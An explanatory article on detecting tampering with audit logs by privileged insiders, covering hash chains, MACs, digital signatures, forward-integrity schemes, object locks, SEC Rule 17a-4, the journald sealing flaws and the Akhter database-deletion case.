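# Detecting tampering with audit logs by insiders who have storage access

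## Audit logs, insiders and the basic tools for protecting records

An audit log is a record of events on a computer system, kept so that someone can later establish what happened. Banks log payments, hospitals log who opened which patient's file, and companies that run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) log what the agents did. The people who run such a system can usually change its log, which often records their own conduct. Cryptography can make their changes detectable when someone checks the log, but it cannot stop a person who controls the storage from making them.

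### What an audit log contains and who reads it

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an event as an observable occurrence on a computing asset, and a log as a set of entries, each with information about one event. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, lists six things an entry has to establish: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, programs or objects involved.

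The sample log below covers those six points for a small invented payments system, in which a clerk refunds a customer's card. All four events happened on the payments server, so the table has no column for location.

| Entry | Time (UTC) | Who | Source | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:11 | Osei, clerk | Workstation 14 | Created refund 7731: £480 to card ending 2291 | Success |
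| 2 | 09:15:40 | Lind, administrator | Admin console | Changed refund 7731: now to card ending 6058 | Success |
| 3 | 09:16:05 | Baran, manager | Workstation 22 | Approved refund 7731 | Success |
| 4 | 09:30:00 | Payment program | Payments server | Sent refund 7731 | Success |

If the customer complains that no money arrived, an investigator needs entry 2. It shows that Lind, who administers the server, redirected the refund 25 seconds before Baran approved it. If Lind's name were replaced with Osei's, the log would implicate the clerk instead.

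No organisation logs everything. An operating system, the software that runs the machine, can handle hundreds of thousands of requests from programs every second, and recording each one slows the machine down. NIST therefore has organisations choose which types of event to log and write down why that choice will be adequate for investigating an incident afterwards. For systems that handle card data, the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires some types of event to be logged. Its logging rules, which Microsoft's *Requirement 10* reproduces, cover every action by anyone with administrative access, every access to the audit logs themselves, and every start, stop or pause of logging. The first of these rules covers Lind's change in entry 2.

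Most log review is routine. Under PCI DSS, an organisation reviews its most important logs at least once a day, with automated help, and keeps twelve months of log history, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis. Security staff look for break-ins, fraud and policy breaches, while technical staff look for faults. They may send findings to an incident response team, a help desk or a privacy office. After a serious incident, forensic investigators and outside auditors examine the records, and they may have no reason to trust the staff who provide the logs. The PCI Security Standards Council (2014) says the logging rules are meant to provide an "accurate and unaltered record" of who did what, where, when and how, but an outside reader has to establish whether a given log is unaltered.

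### Why file permissions do not bind an administrator

The obvious protection is a rule that nobody may edit the log. Operating systems enforce such rules through file permissions, which control which accounts may read a file, write to it, add to its end or delete it. When Osei's program tries to open the log for editing, the operating system checks the permissions and blocks the attempt. That works against Osei, who has no other route to the file.

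Lind, however, administers the operating system that enforces the rule. An administrator's job includes changing permissions, installing software and looking after the disks. Lind therefore has *storage access*, the ability to change or delete the stored bytes of a log, regardless of what the logging program permits. A *privileged operator* is a person, organisation or program that runs a system and has storage access to its log.

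Ordinary systems do little to narrow this gap. *CUSTOS*, a 2020 paper by Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues on detecting changes to operating system logs, notes that common operating systems give their logs no special protection, and that root access (full administrative power over a machine) is often enough to alter any of the evidence covertly. It cites industry reports in which 72% of incident response specialists had come across tampered logs during an investigation. That figure counts specialists who had ever seen a case, so it doesn't show how often investigations involve tampering. The paper is mainly about outside intruders, but an intruder with root access can do to the log what a dishonest administrator can.

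NIST warns that privileged users whom the log is supposed to audit may modify its records or inhibit the logging. The remedies in its catalogue include letting only some administrators manage the logs, giving others read-only access, requiring two people to approve a deletion, and storing the log on a physically separate system. These all reduce the number of people who have storage access, but not to zero, because someone administers the separate system too.

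Microsoft tells customers of Entra ID, its service for managing accounts and sign-ins, that they cannot wipe or modify its logs, and advises them to monitor access to any logs they export to other systems. A customer's administrator has no storage access to the original logs, which sit on Microsoft's machines, but may well have it to the exported copy and could then change or delete that copy.

### Four levels of insider control

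What an insider can do to a log undetected depends on what else the insider controls. Most cases fall into four levels of control, each of which includes the powers of the levels before it. The second level involves a *key*, a secret value that a logging program uses to make protective tags for its entries.

1. **The insider can change the stored log.** A technician who maintains the company's disks can edit or delete the bytes of entry 2 but has no access to secrets inside the payments server.
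2. **The insider also holds the current key.** If the key sits on the payments server, Lind can probably read it, and can then make tags that look exactly like those of the logging program.
3. **The insider also controls the program that writes the log.** Lind can now affect what enters the log in the first place. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, state the consequence bluntly: no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken control of the machine, because from then on the machine writes whatever the attacker wants.
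4. **The insider also controls the checker and the copies it compares against.** A payments company that runs its own servers, holds all the backups and does its own audits is at this level in the eyes of a customer or a regulator. When such a company reports that its log passed the check, the outsider has only the company's word.

The levels describe a party's relation to one log, and job titles are a poor guide to them. Lind might be at level 3 for the payments log and have no level for the bank's record of the same refund. Real organisations also have combinations that the levels leave out, such as a developer who writes the logging program but cannot access the stored entries. The levels are still useful because the protections described below fail at different levels.

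### Hashes, MACs and digital signatures

A *hash* is a short value that a program computes from data. According to NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), the input can have any length, the output has a fixed length, and the calculation needs no key. With a well-designed hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, or any two inputs that produce the same hash. If someone changes Lind's name in entry 2 to Osei's, the entry's hash changes.

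Anyone can compute a hash, though, including the insider. If the payments log stored each entry's hash beside the entry, an insider at level 1 could change entry 2 and replace its hash with a matching one. A plain hash helps only a reader who obtained it from somewhere the insider cannot reach.

A *message authentication code* (MAC) adds a secret. It is a tag on data that only holders of a shared secret key can make or check. The most common construction, HMAC, builds the tag from an ordinary hash function H. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, give the formula as

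T = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

Here M is the message, K is the secret key after adjustment to a fixed length, and ipad and opad are fixed bit patterns. ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The program combines the key with ipad and hashes the result together with the message. It then combines the key with opad and hashes that result together with the first hash to produce the tag. The checker, who has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the tags. The technician at level 1 can still edit entry 2 but cannot produce the correct tag for the new text.

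The weakness of a MAC is that checking a tag requires the same key as making one. A valid tag shows that someone who knows the key made it, and Sönmez Turan and Brandão point out that this assurance does not transfer to third parties. If the logging program shares its key with the company's internal auditor, the auditor can be confident about entry 2, provided nobody else has the key. But a court can't rely on the tag in the same way, because the auditor could have made a valid tag for a false entry. If the company also gives its bank the key to check the log, the bank can forge entries too.

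*Digital signatures* separate the power to create a tag from the power to check it. The signer creates the tag with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and can share the public key freely, because nobody can work out the private key from it. The signing program hashes the data, then signs the hash. According to *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), the recipient can use the signature as evidence to a third party that the claimed signatory generated it, though it is harder to establish what that proves about a particular person. Signatures are very useful for a log with outside readers, because customers, banks and regulators can all check the entries without being able to write them.

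| Tag | Who can make it | Who can check it | Lowest level at which an insider can make a valid one for a changed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Anyone with the data | Anyone with the data | 1 |
| MAC | Holders of the shared secret key | Holders of the same key | 2 |
| Digital signature | The holder of the private key | Anyone with the public key | 2 |

The 2s in the last column apply when one key protects the whole log. Some designs replace the key as the log grows, so that the current key cannot be used for older entries.

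### Chaining the entries

Tagging each entry separately protects its text but not its place in the log. If each entry carried only its own signature, an insider at level 1 could remove entry 2 and its signature, and the three remaining entries would all pass verification. Signed entry numbers would expose the gap. A *hash chain* would too, and it also lets one tag cover the whole log.

A hash chain is a log in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here is the sample log in chained form, with invented four-character hashes. Entry 1 has no predecessor, so it uses zeros in place of a previous hash.

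| Entry | Content (shortened) | Hash of the previous entry, stored in this one | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Osei created refund 7731 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Lind changed the card | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Baran approved the refund | a94b | 30d2 |
| 4 | Payment program sent the refund | 30d2 | e5f8 |

The hash in the last column covers everything in the entry, including the stored hash of its predecessor. (Four characters are enough for illustration only. They allow 65,536 different values, and a computer would find two entries with the same one almost at once. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, or 64 such characters.)

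Now suppose someone with storage access replaces Lind's name in entry 2 with Osei's. A checker starts at the top. Entry 1 hashes to 7c1e, which matches the value in entry 2. The edited entry 2 hashes to 61b7, but entry 3 still holds a94b, so that link is broken. Entry 3 still hashes to 30d2, which matches the value in entry 4, and this points to entry 2 as the altered one. If entry 2 were removed instead, the check would also fail at entry 3, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 7c1e.

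An investigator can't recover the original text from the broken link, because nobody can reverse a hash, but can test a guess at what the text was. Restoring Lind's name to entry 2, with every other character as it originally was, produces the hash a94b again.

In Schneier and Kelsey's design each entry carries a running hash and a MAC on that hash:

Y_j = hash(Y_{j−1}, E(D_j), W_j)

Z_j = MAC(Y_j)

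D_j is the data in entry j, E(D_j) is that data encrypted, and W_j is the entry's type. Since Y_4 depends on Y_3, which depends on Y_2 and so on, a correct MAC on Y_4 covers all four entries, and a checker who has the log needs to authenticate only that one value. Because the chain hashes the encrypted data, a reviewer can follow it from end to end without being able to read the card numbers.

The MAC, or a signature in other designs, is essential because the chain alone contains no secret. An insider at level 1 could recompute every hash from entry 2 onwards and leave no broken link, but could not make a valid tag for the new final hash.

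## The difference between detecting and preventing changes to a log

A signed hash chain would reveal a technician's edit to entry 2 of the payments log, but only when someone checked the chain, and the original text may be gone by then.

### Tamper-proof, tamper-resistant and tamper-evident

A record is *tamper-proof* if nobody can alter or delete it. It is *tamper-resistant* if altering it takes unusual effort, skill or access. It is *tamper-evident* if any change to it will show when someone checks. A record can be tamper-resistant without being tamper-evident, and vice versa.

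A bound paper ledger, written in ink on numbered pages, hinders changes and helps reveal them. Scraping off ink is slow and leaves a rough patch, and tearing out a page leaves a gap in the numbers. But anyone with access to the ledger can burn it, and a bookkeeper with a blank ledger and enough time can copy out the whole book with one line changed.

A sealed envelope is easy to tear open, but people use it because the tear shows. It stops being useful if the person who opens it can replace it with an identical envelope and seal.

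An ordinary database table does worse than either against an administrator. When Lind changes the card number on refund 7731, the new number replaces the old one, and the table looks as if the new number had always been there. The table is quite resistant to changes by Osei, who has no permission to edit it. Adding a signed hash chain makes Lind's change evident, provided Lind cannot use the signing key, but does not make the change any harder to carry out.

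None of the three is tamper-proof, and how well each one resists tampering depends on who is attempting it. *Tamper prevention* means making it impossible for a particular party to alter or delete a stored record, so a claim of prevention has to name that party. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach consider insiders with high-level access who can subvert the logging system itself. They write that tamper resistance against such insiders "might be impossible", but that a log should still give a strong guarantee of detection.

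### Why cryptography cannot prevent deletion

Schneier and Kelsey had reached much the same view in 1998. Neither paper sets the argument out in steps, but it can be put like this:

1. The privileged operator can change or delete any byte in the log's storage.
2. The log, including its tags and every copy of it, consists of bytes in that storage.
3. Cryptographic methods compute values from data. They affect which records will pass a check, but not which bytes a disk will accept.
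4. Therefore the operator can delete any entry, or the whole log, and no cryptographic method can stop it.

Step 3 matters most. A digital signature makes it infeasible to produce a valid tag for a false entry, but someone who deletes an entry doesn't need to produce a tag.

Encrypting the entries, as Schneier and Kelsey do, helps a little more, because damaging entries are harder to pick out when they can't be read. But Lind knows what happened at 09:15 and could remove everything from that morning.

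Schneier and Kelsey state flatly that cryptography cannot prevent deletion, and that it can guarantee detection only if the logging machine eventually communicates with a trusted one. Crosby and Wallach make a more cautious claim about digital records in general. They call it "impractical" to prevent the destruction or alteration of records in the custody of a Byzantine logger, meaning one that may behave in any way, including dishonestly.

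They also make different assumptions about the operator. Schneier and Kelsey trust the logging machine until an attacker takes it over, whereas Crosby and Wallach never trust theirs. This difference greatly affects how to design a log, but it doesn't affect the argument above, because the adversary ends up with storage access in both cases.

Detecting a deletion also doesn't recover the contents of the deleted record. Schneier and Kelsey point out that when the trusted machine finds a gap, either the logging machine did something improper that now has no record, or it did something proper and someone has deleted the record. If entry 2 disappears from the payments log, the bank can tell from the gap that an entry is missing between 09:02 and 09:16, but not that Lind redirected a refund.

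Even detection depends on someone auditing the log. Crosby and Wallach observe that if a logger knows nobody will audit a particular entry, it can alter that entry undetected, and the log is then by definition not tamper-evident.

### Storage that prevents deletion for a stated party

The argument can fail at step 1, if the storage doesn't allow deletion, or at step 2, if a copy exists somewhere the operator can't reach. Schneier and Kelsey mention both. They write that preventing deletion takes hardware such as a writable CD, a WORM ("write once, read many") disk or a paper printout, and that the computer security writer Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They also write that if the logging machine has a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted machine, it can send each new entry there immediately, and the problem they set out to solve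 does not arise.

Prevention is possible, but only against some people. An intruder working from another country can't alter a log on a write-once disc, because the drive can't rewrite it. However, someone with the key to the cabinet can destroy the disc or replace it with one that holds an altered log. Similarly, a copy on a remote server is safe from an insider who has no access to that server, but the server's own administrators can delete it. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge this limit. They say "we are willing to trust" that no attacker can change the logs once the trusted machine has them.

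Crosby and Wallach discuss another option, building the logger from tamper-resistant hardware. Its security then depends on how well the hardware withstands an attacker with complete physical access to it, which the operator usually has.

Cloud storage companies offer a software version of the write-once disc, called a retention lock or object lock. The customer sets a date, and until then the provider's software refuses to overwrite or delete the stored file. Amazon's S3 Object Lock has two modes, which differ in whom they bind:

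- **Governance mode** stops most users from deleting a locked file or changing its lock. Users with a special permission can override it, and the customer's own administrators decide who gets that permission.
- **Compliance mode** has no such override. No user in the customer's account can delete the file or shorten its retention period, and that includes the root user, the login with full power over the account. Users with the right permission can still extend the period.

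Suppose the payments company copies its log to Amazon every minute. In governance mode, the lock protects the copy from accidents and junior staff, but the colleague who runs the cloud account can still remove the lock. In compliance mode, nobody at the company can delete just the file that holds entry 2, even if the chief executive orders it. According to Amazon's documentation, however, the lock ends if the company closes its whole account. The lock also does not constrain Amazon, which owns the disks and runs the software that enforces it.

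| Protection | Who can no longer delete the record | Who still can |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once disc | Anyone working through the drive | Whoever has the disc in their hands |
| Copy on a remote server | Administrators of the original server | Administrators of the remote server |
| Object lock, governance mode | Ordinary users of the account | Users with the override permission |
| Object lock, compliance mode | Every user acting within the account | The storage provider, and anyone who can close the account |

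In every row, the power to delete has moved to someone else, which can still be a large improvement. An Amazon engineer has no reason to care about refund 7731, so Lind would have to find an engineer there and persuade them to risk their job. The company can also tell a regulator that it could have altered its own log only with its storage provider's help, which is much better than admitting it could have done so alone.

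Compliance mode has drawbacks too. If a program writes customers' passwords into the log by mistake, the company cannot remove them from the locked copy until the lock expires, and it has to pay for the storage in the meantime. The lock also protects entries only after the company uploads them, so if Lind alters entry 2 before then, Amazon will preserve the altered version.

### The choice in SEC Rule 17a-4

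The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to insist on prevention but now accepts an alternative. Its Rule 17a-4 sets how long, and in what form, broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account) must keep records such as order tickets, trade confirmations and business messages. From 1997, firms that kept these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Firms complained that they had to run separate write-once archives just for the regulator, alongside the systems they worked with.

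The SEC amended the rule in October 2022, and broker-dealers have had to comply with the new version since May 2023. Under paragraph (f)(2)(i), a firm may still keep its electronic records exclusively in a format that cannot be rewritten or erased. Alternatively, it may keep each record with a complete, time-stamped audit trail for as long as the rule requires it to retain the record. The trail has to contain:

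- all changes to the record and deletions of any part of it;
- the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted it;
- where applicable, the identity of the person who took that action;
- any other information the firm needs to show that the record is authentic, and to re-create the original if someone changes or deletes it.

Tamper evidence alone does not meet the duty to re-create the original. A hash of an order ticket would reveal that the price had been changed but would not preserve the old price. A firm that chooses the audit trail therefore has to store the old version where people who can edit the new one cannot alter or delete it.

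The audit trail works well against a trader who quietly corrects an embarrassing ticket. It works less well against the firm as a whole, because the trail is itself a log, and the firm has privileged access to it. If an administrator with storage access destroyed both a ticket and its trail, the firm would be in breach of the rule, but the ticket could not be recovered from the trail.

The rule has other provisions that reduce this risk, whichever option the firm chooses. The firm must have a backup system or other redundancy. Either a senior executive or an unaffiliated third party must also have access to the records and formally undertake to provide them to regulators if the firm does not. The third party protects better against a dishonest firm, for the same reason that an outside storage provider does.

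### Whether detection deters tampering

A supporter of tamper-evident logs might reply that prevention hardly matters, because insiders who expect to be found out will leave the log alone. This depends on more than the quality of the detection. Let g be what the insider gains by tampering, p the chance that someone detects it, q the chance that detection leads to the culprit being identified and punished, and s the size of the penalty, in the same units as g. For an insider who simply weighs up the odds, tampering is a bad bet only if

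g < p × q × s

Suppose the gain from tampering is 100 and the penalty is 1,000. The log is excellent, so p = 0.99, but investigators rarely establish who was responsible, so q = 0.05. The expected penalty is 0.99 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 49.5, about half the gain, so the insider still benefits on average from tampering.

| Case | p | q | s | Expected penalty | Is a gain of 100 still worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
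| Starting point | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 49.5 | Yes |
| Perfect detection | 1 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | Yes |
| Double the penalty | 0.99 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 99 | Yes, barely |
| Slightly better tracing | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1,000 | 108.9 | No |
| Poor detection, good tracing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 250 | No |

Once detection is nearly certain, better cryptography adds almost nothing to deterrence. Raising q from 5% to 11% deters tampering more than doubling the penalty does. The log in the last row detects only half of all tampering, but deters it far better than the excellent log in the first row because culprits are much more likely to be punished once caught.

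The numbers are invented, but a low q is easy to imagine. A broken hash chain shows that entry 2 has changed, but not who changed it. If six administrators share one password, all six are suspects, and an employer can't fairly dismiss any of them on that evidence alone.

The model also treats g as fixed, but g depends on what the log would reveal. If entry 2 could send Lind to prison for fraud, removing it is worth far more than 100 to him, and a penalty that would deter a clerk from hiding a late arrival at work will not deter Lind. Deterrence is therefore likely to be weakest for the entries that matter most, unless the penalty for tampering rises with the seriousness of what the tampering hides. The model also leaves out insiders who act without weighing the odds.

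### The Akhter case

The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter were engineers at a Washington software company that served more than 45 US federal agencies. Court documents call it Company-1, but Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a Bloomberg News report, identified it as Opexus, whose products help agencies manage investigations and Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests. Both brothers had served prison sentences after pleading guilty to hacking and fraud charges in 2015. When Opexus learned of this, it dismissed them in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

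The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives a timeline of the next hour. Opexus disabled Sohaib's account and network connection at about 4:50 p.m., and his attempt to get in five minutes later failed. His brother Muneeb's access still worked, and between 4:56 and 5:52 p.m. Muneeb deleted about 96 databases of government information. Disabling Sohaib's account, an ordinary administrative step, prevented him from doing any damage through it, but Opexus had not yet done the same for Muneeb.

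At 4:59 p.m., a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the database servers' logs. At 5:44, he asked a similar question about another kind of server log. Prosecutors allege that the brothers deleted event logs, and that three days later someone working with them wiped both company laptops by reinstalling the operating systems. According to the Justice Department's December 2025 announcement, *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, this happened before the laptops were returned to the company.

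Prosecutors still had the wording and time of both questions to the AI tool. They also quote a conversation from 5:14 p.m., in which Sohaib predicted a raid and Muneeb promised to clean up. The indictment does not identify the source, but the exact words and time suggest a recording, evidently one the brothers did not control. Clearing the database servers' logs could not have removed it, because those servers don't record conversations.

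Claims Journal reported that investigators from the security firm Mandiant separately linked Muneeb's user account to the deletions and to the copying of 1,805 files to a USB drive. Mandiant counted more than 30 deleted databases, well below the prosecutors' figure. It might have been harder to identify a person from the databases' own records, because Sohaib claimed in an email to government staff that day that everyone used the same username and password to access them. If he was right, a database log would have shown a shared login instead of a name, which would make q small.

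Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* listed a maximum sentence of 21 years for him and a sentencing date of 9 September. The case page, last updated in July, lists one sentencing hearing, on 16 December 2026, and does not specify which brother it is for. Neither document records a sentence.

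The case is discouraging evidence about deterrence, because both men knew from experience that people go to prison for hacking. But it is only one case, and court records don't include dismissed engineers who decide against hacking.

The convictions did not bring back the missing data. Most of the deleted databases held agencies' working records, such as FOIA requests and investigation files, and what the agencies recovered depended on who had copies. Opexus restored the databases of the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, from a backup made on 14 February. Anything entered after that was permanently lost, according to a letter from the National Archives (2025). The Peace Corps' *Alert to Our FOIA Requesters* (2025) asked everyone who submitted a request on 18 February to resubmit it.

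Other agencies fared better. The Export-Import Bank initially lost tracking data for 12 requests, but Opexus recovered most of it and the bank filled in the rest from its own systems (National Archives, 2025). The IRS reported no losses, according to Fischer (2025), the National Archives official who closed the inquiry.

System audit logs disappeared too, according to the letter about the General Services Administration, which does not explain whether Muneeb targeted them or they were lost with the databases. Prosecutors could do without some of those logs because other records showed who had done what, but an agency could not reconstruct a citizen's request from such records. A tamper-evident log of the database servers might have strengthened the evidence against Muneeb, but only a copy could replace a lost request. In February 2026, almost a year after the deletions, the chairman of the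 Senate HELP Committee (2026), which oversees health, education, labor and pensions, was still asking Opexus whether it had recovered the databases.

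## Protecting entries written before a machine is taken over

Until an entry reaches another machine, only its tag protects it, and an insider who reads the server's key can forge tags. If the server replaces the key as the log grows, the insider can forge tags only for later entries.

A log has *forward integrity* if someone who takes over the machine can't change entries written before the takeover without being detected. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee introduced the property in a 1997 technical report, *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*. Suppose Lind first gets access to the logging program's key at 09:20, when he gains full control of the payments server. With forward integrity, he can't alter the entries from 09:02, 09:15 and 09:16 without a later check revealing it.

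Bellare and Yee divided time into periods and gave each period its own MAC key. According to Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, the machine numbers its entries and ends each period with a special entry that records the number of entries in that period.

### A key that changes with every entry

Schneier and Kelsey's scheme replaces the key after every entry. The logging machine shares a starting key, A_0, with a trusted machine in a secure location. Either machine may generate A_0 and send it to the other in encrypted form. The trusted machine keeps A_0, while the logging machine soon replaces its copy.

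To write entry j, the logging machine takes the current key A_j and does the following:

1. It derives an encryption key, K_j = hash("Encryption Key", W_j, A_j), and encrypts the data D_j with it. W_j is the entry's type.
2. It extends the hash chain: Y_j = hash(Y_{j−1}, E(D_j), W_j).
3. It tags the new link with the current key: Z_j = MAC_{A_j}(Y_j).
4. It stores the type, the encrypted data, Y_j and Z_j as the log entry.
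5. It calculates the next key, A_{j+1} = hash("Increment Hash", A_j), and permanently erases A_j and K_j.

The quoted phrases are fixed labels that make the two calculations based on A_j give different results. The last step provides forward integrity. Anyone who has A_2 can calculate A_3, but nobody can reverse the hash to get A_2 from A_3.

Here are the first three entries of the payments log, again with invented four-character values. Entry 0 is a start-up record. It used A_0, and the chain value after it is Y_0 = 7e52.

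| Entry | Key A_j | Chain value Y_j | Tag Z_j | Next key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Osei created the refund | 4f20 | c83a | 17be | b6d1 |
| 2. Lind changed the card | b6d1 | 05f7 | e94c | 2c88 |
| 3. Baran approved the refund | 2c88 | 9a16 | 603d | d75e |

For entry 2, the machine hashes c83a with the encrypted data and the entry type, which gives 05f7. It makes a MAC on 05f7 with the key b6d1, which gives e94c. Then it hashes b6d1 to get 2c88 and erases b6d1.

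When Lind takes over at 09:20, he finds three entries and one key, d75e. He can change entry 2 and recalculate Y_2 and Y_3, but the new values would need tags made with keys b6d1 and 2c88, which the server no longer has. The trusted machine can regenerate both keys from A_0, so when it receives the log, it can detect that the tags Z_2 and Z_3 don't match the new values.

If Lind gained control while the machine was still writing entry 3, before it replaced the key, he would find that key, 2c88. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge in a footnote that the entry in progress then has no protection.

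Entries written after the takeover have no protection either. Lind can calculate every later key from d75e, just as the server does. If he writes a fourth entry saying that Osei cancelled the refund, its tag will be correct, and the trusted machine can't distinguish it from an honest entry. Ma and Tsudik allow an exception if a trusted server or special hardware regularly helps renew the keys. That could restore protection after an intruder has left, but an intruder who still controls the logging program can have it tag false entries with the new key too.

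The scheme also protects the start and end of the log. At the start, the trusted machine confirms that it has received A_0, and the logging machine records the confirmation in the log, so an attacker can't delete the whole log and pretend it never existed. At the end, the logging machine writes a closing entry and erases the last key. If the payments server closes its log at 18:00, an intruder who arrives at 18:05 won't find a key there.

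The designer chooses how often the two machines communicate, a setting Schneier and Kelsey call a "knob". The logging machine should send its entries at least once or twice a minute if a takeover is likely every minute, but it can send them much less often if takeovers are rare.

### Truncation and delayed detection

Ten years later, Ma and Tsudik pointed out two gaps in this design and in Bellare and Yee's.

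*Truncation* is the removal of the most recent entries, which leaves a shorter log that looks valid. An intruder has good reason to remove these entries because they are the most likely to show the break-in. If the payments log stopped after entry 1, its chain would be intact and the tag 17be would be correct. The trusted machine would detect the loss only if it had the expected entry count.

An intruder who shortens the log can neither continue it nor close it properly, because the next entry would need the erased key b6d1. But a log that stops without being closed could also be the result of a crash. Writing entries at a fixed rate would let the trusted machine predict the log's length. Ma and Tsudik consider this impractical, because real events come at uneven intervals and a fixed rate would waste capacity.

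*Delayed detection* affects people who check the log before the trusted machine has received all of it. Schneier and Kelsey allow for a reviewer, such as the company's internal auditor, who can read some entries but has none of the authentication keys. The auditor follows the hash chain and asks the trusted machine to confirm only the last tag. This is normally enough because the last chain value depends on every entry before it.

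This shortcut fails after a takeover. The intruder has the current key, so a correct last tag no longer shows that the earlier part of the chain is genuine. The older tags would reveal a change, but the auditor cannot check them. The trusted machine will find the mismatch once it has the full log and checks each tag, but by then the auditor may have cleared Lind and blamed Osei. Ma and Tsudik add that the original paper never mentions checking each tag.

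### One tag for the whole log

Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to keep a single tag that covers the entire log, and to update it with each entry. In the version that uses MACs, the tag after entry i is

μ_i = H(μ_{i−1} ‖ mac_{A_i}(L_i))

Here L_i is the entry, A_i is the current key, and H is a hash function. The machine makes a MAC for the new entry, joins it to the existing tag, and hashes the result to get a new tag, which replaces the old one. It then erases the separate MAC and the old key.

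After entry 3, the payments server holds the three entries and μ_3. To pass off a log that ends after entry 1 as complete, Lind would need μ_1, which he can't calculate from μ_3. He has to either keep all three entries or discard the tag. The trusted machine has a record that a log exists, so it can detect a missing tag. This protection depends on the server keeping no earlier versions of the tag, including in backups.

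The MAC version keeps two tags with separate starting keys. Reviewers can check one without help, and the trusted machine checks the other. But a reviewer who can check a MAC can also forge it, so a dishonest reviewer could still alter the log and deceive the others until the trusted machine checked its own tag.

A second version uses digital signatures instead and closes both gaps. The machine combines the signatures on all entries into one *aggregate signature* and replaces its private key after each entry. Anyone with the public key can check the log immediately, without the trusted machine, but an outside body must certify at the start that the public key belongs to this log.

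Signatures take much more computing than MACs. Ma and Tsudik tested three signature schemes on a 1.73 GHz laptop:

| Scheme | Time to add an entry | Time to check 10,000 entries | Extra storage for 10,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM | 5.55 ms | 21 seconds | 1.62% |
| AR | 11.66 ms | 81 seconds | 0.03% |
| BLS | 30 ms | 331 seconds | 0.02% |

(The storage figures apply if an entry is about as large as a signature.) At 5.55 milliseconds per signature, the laptop could sign about 180 entries a second. That is enough for a log of refunds, but an operating system can produce hundreds of thousands of events a second, and newer hardware alone is unlikely to make signing keep up with that rate.

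With a single tag, a failed check also shows only that something in the log is wrong, not which entry. The machine could keep the individual signatures to find the bad one, but then anyone could combine the first few into a valid tag for a shorter log, making truncation possible again. Ma and Tsudik extended their schemes to prevent this.

*Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) presents LogFAS, a scheme that makes logs faster to verify. The slow part of verifying signatures is calculations such as raising very large numbers to very large powers. Earlier schemes need more of these calculations as the log grows, but LogFAS needs only a small, constant number, plus a fast hash for each entry. A variant can also check selected entries or locate altered ones. However, the logging machine has to store key material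 for every future entry, which a key generation centre prepares before the machine goes into use.

### What failed in the Linux journal

Almost all modern Linux distributions install journald, systemd's logging program. Since 2012 it has offered forward-secure sealing, which an administrator turns on by setting up keys. At the end of each fixed period, for example every 15 minutes, journald seals the new entries with a MAC, derives the next key and erases the old one. The administrator keeps a verification key on another system.

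Dörre and Ottenhues (2023) found in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* that journald's log sealing did not provide forward integrity. Someone who took over a machine could forge entries for any time in the past, and journald's checking tool would report no problem. The sealing had three weaknesses, all present since 2012. The later version of their analysis, *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, also covers the repairs.

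| Guarantee that failed | Why it failed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can forge old entries with a newer key | The tool rejected entries too new for their key, but not entries too old for it | systemd 255 rejects both |
| A check reveals missing entries at the end | Journald wrote no seal for an epoch without entries, so missing epochs looked like quiet ones | systemd 255 requires a continuous sequence of epochs |
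| A filtered view shows every matching entry | The seals did not cover the indexes used for filtering, and the tool checked them incompletely | The researchers supplied a patch, but it was not among the two in systemd 255 |

The failure in the first row defeated the purpose of sealing. A valid MAC showed that an entry had been sealed with a real key. But an intruder could get the later keys, so the tool also had to check that the key belonged to the epoch in which the entry was supposedly written. The underlying theory covered keys and MACs, but nobody had defined precisely what the log as a whole should guarantee. Dörre and Ottenhues attribute the fault to neither the theory nor a simple programming mistake.

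They wrote such a definition and proved that a corrected design satisfies it, provided the MAC scheme is secure. The proof treats a log as a plain sequence of entries. It leaves out the indexes that a real journal file also has, so it doesn't cover the problem with filtered views.

Journald's developers adopted a weaker fix for truncation than the one Dörre and Ottenhues had recommended. This fix generally detects truncation but can miss the loss of some entries if journald stopped and restarted during the last completed epoch before the takeover.

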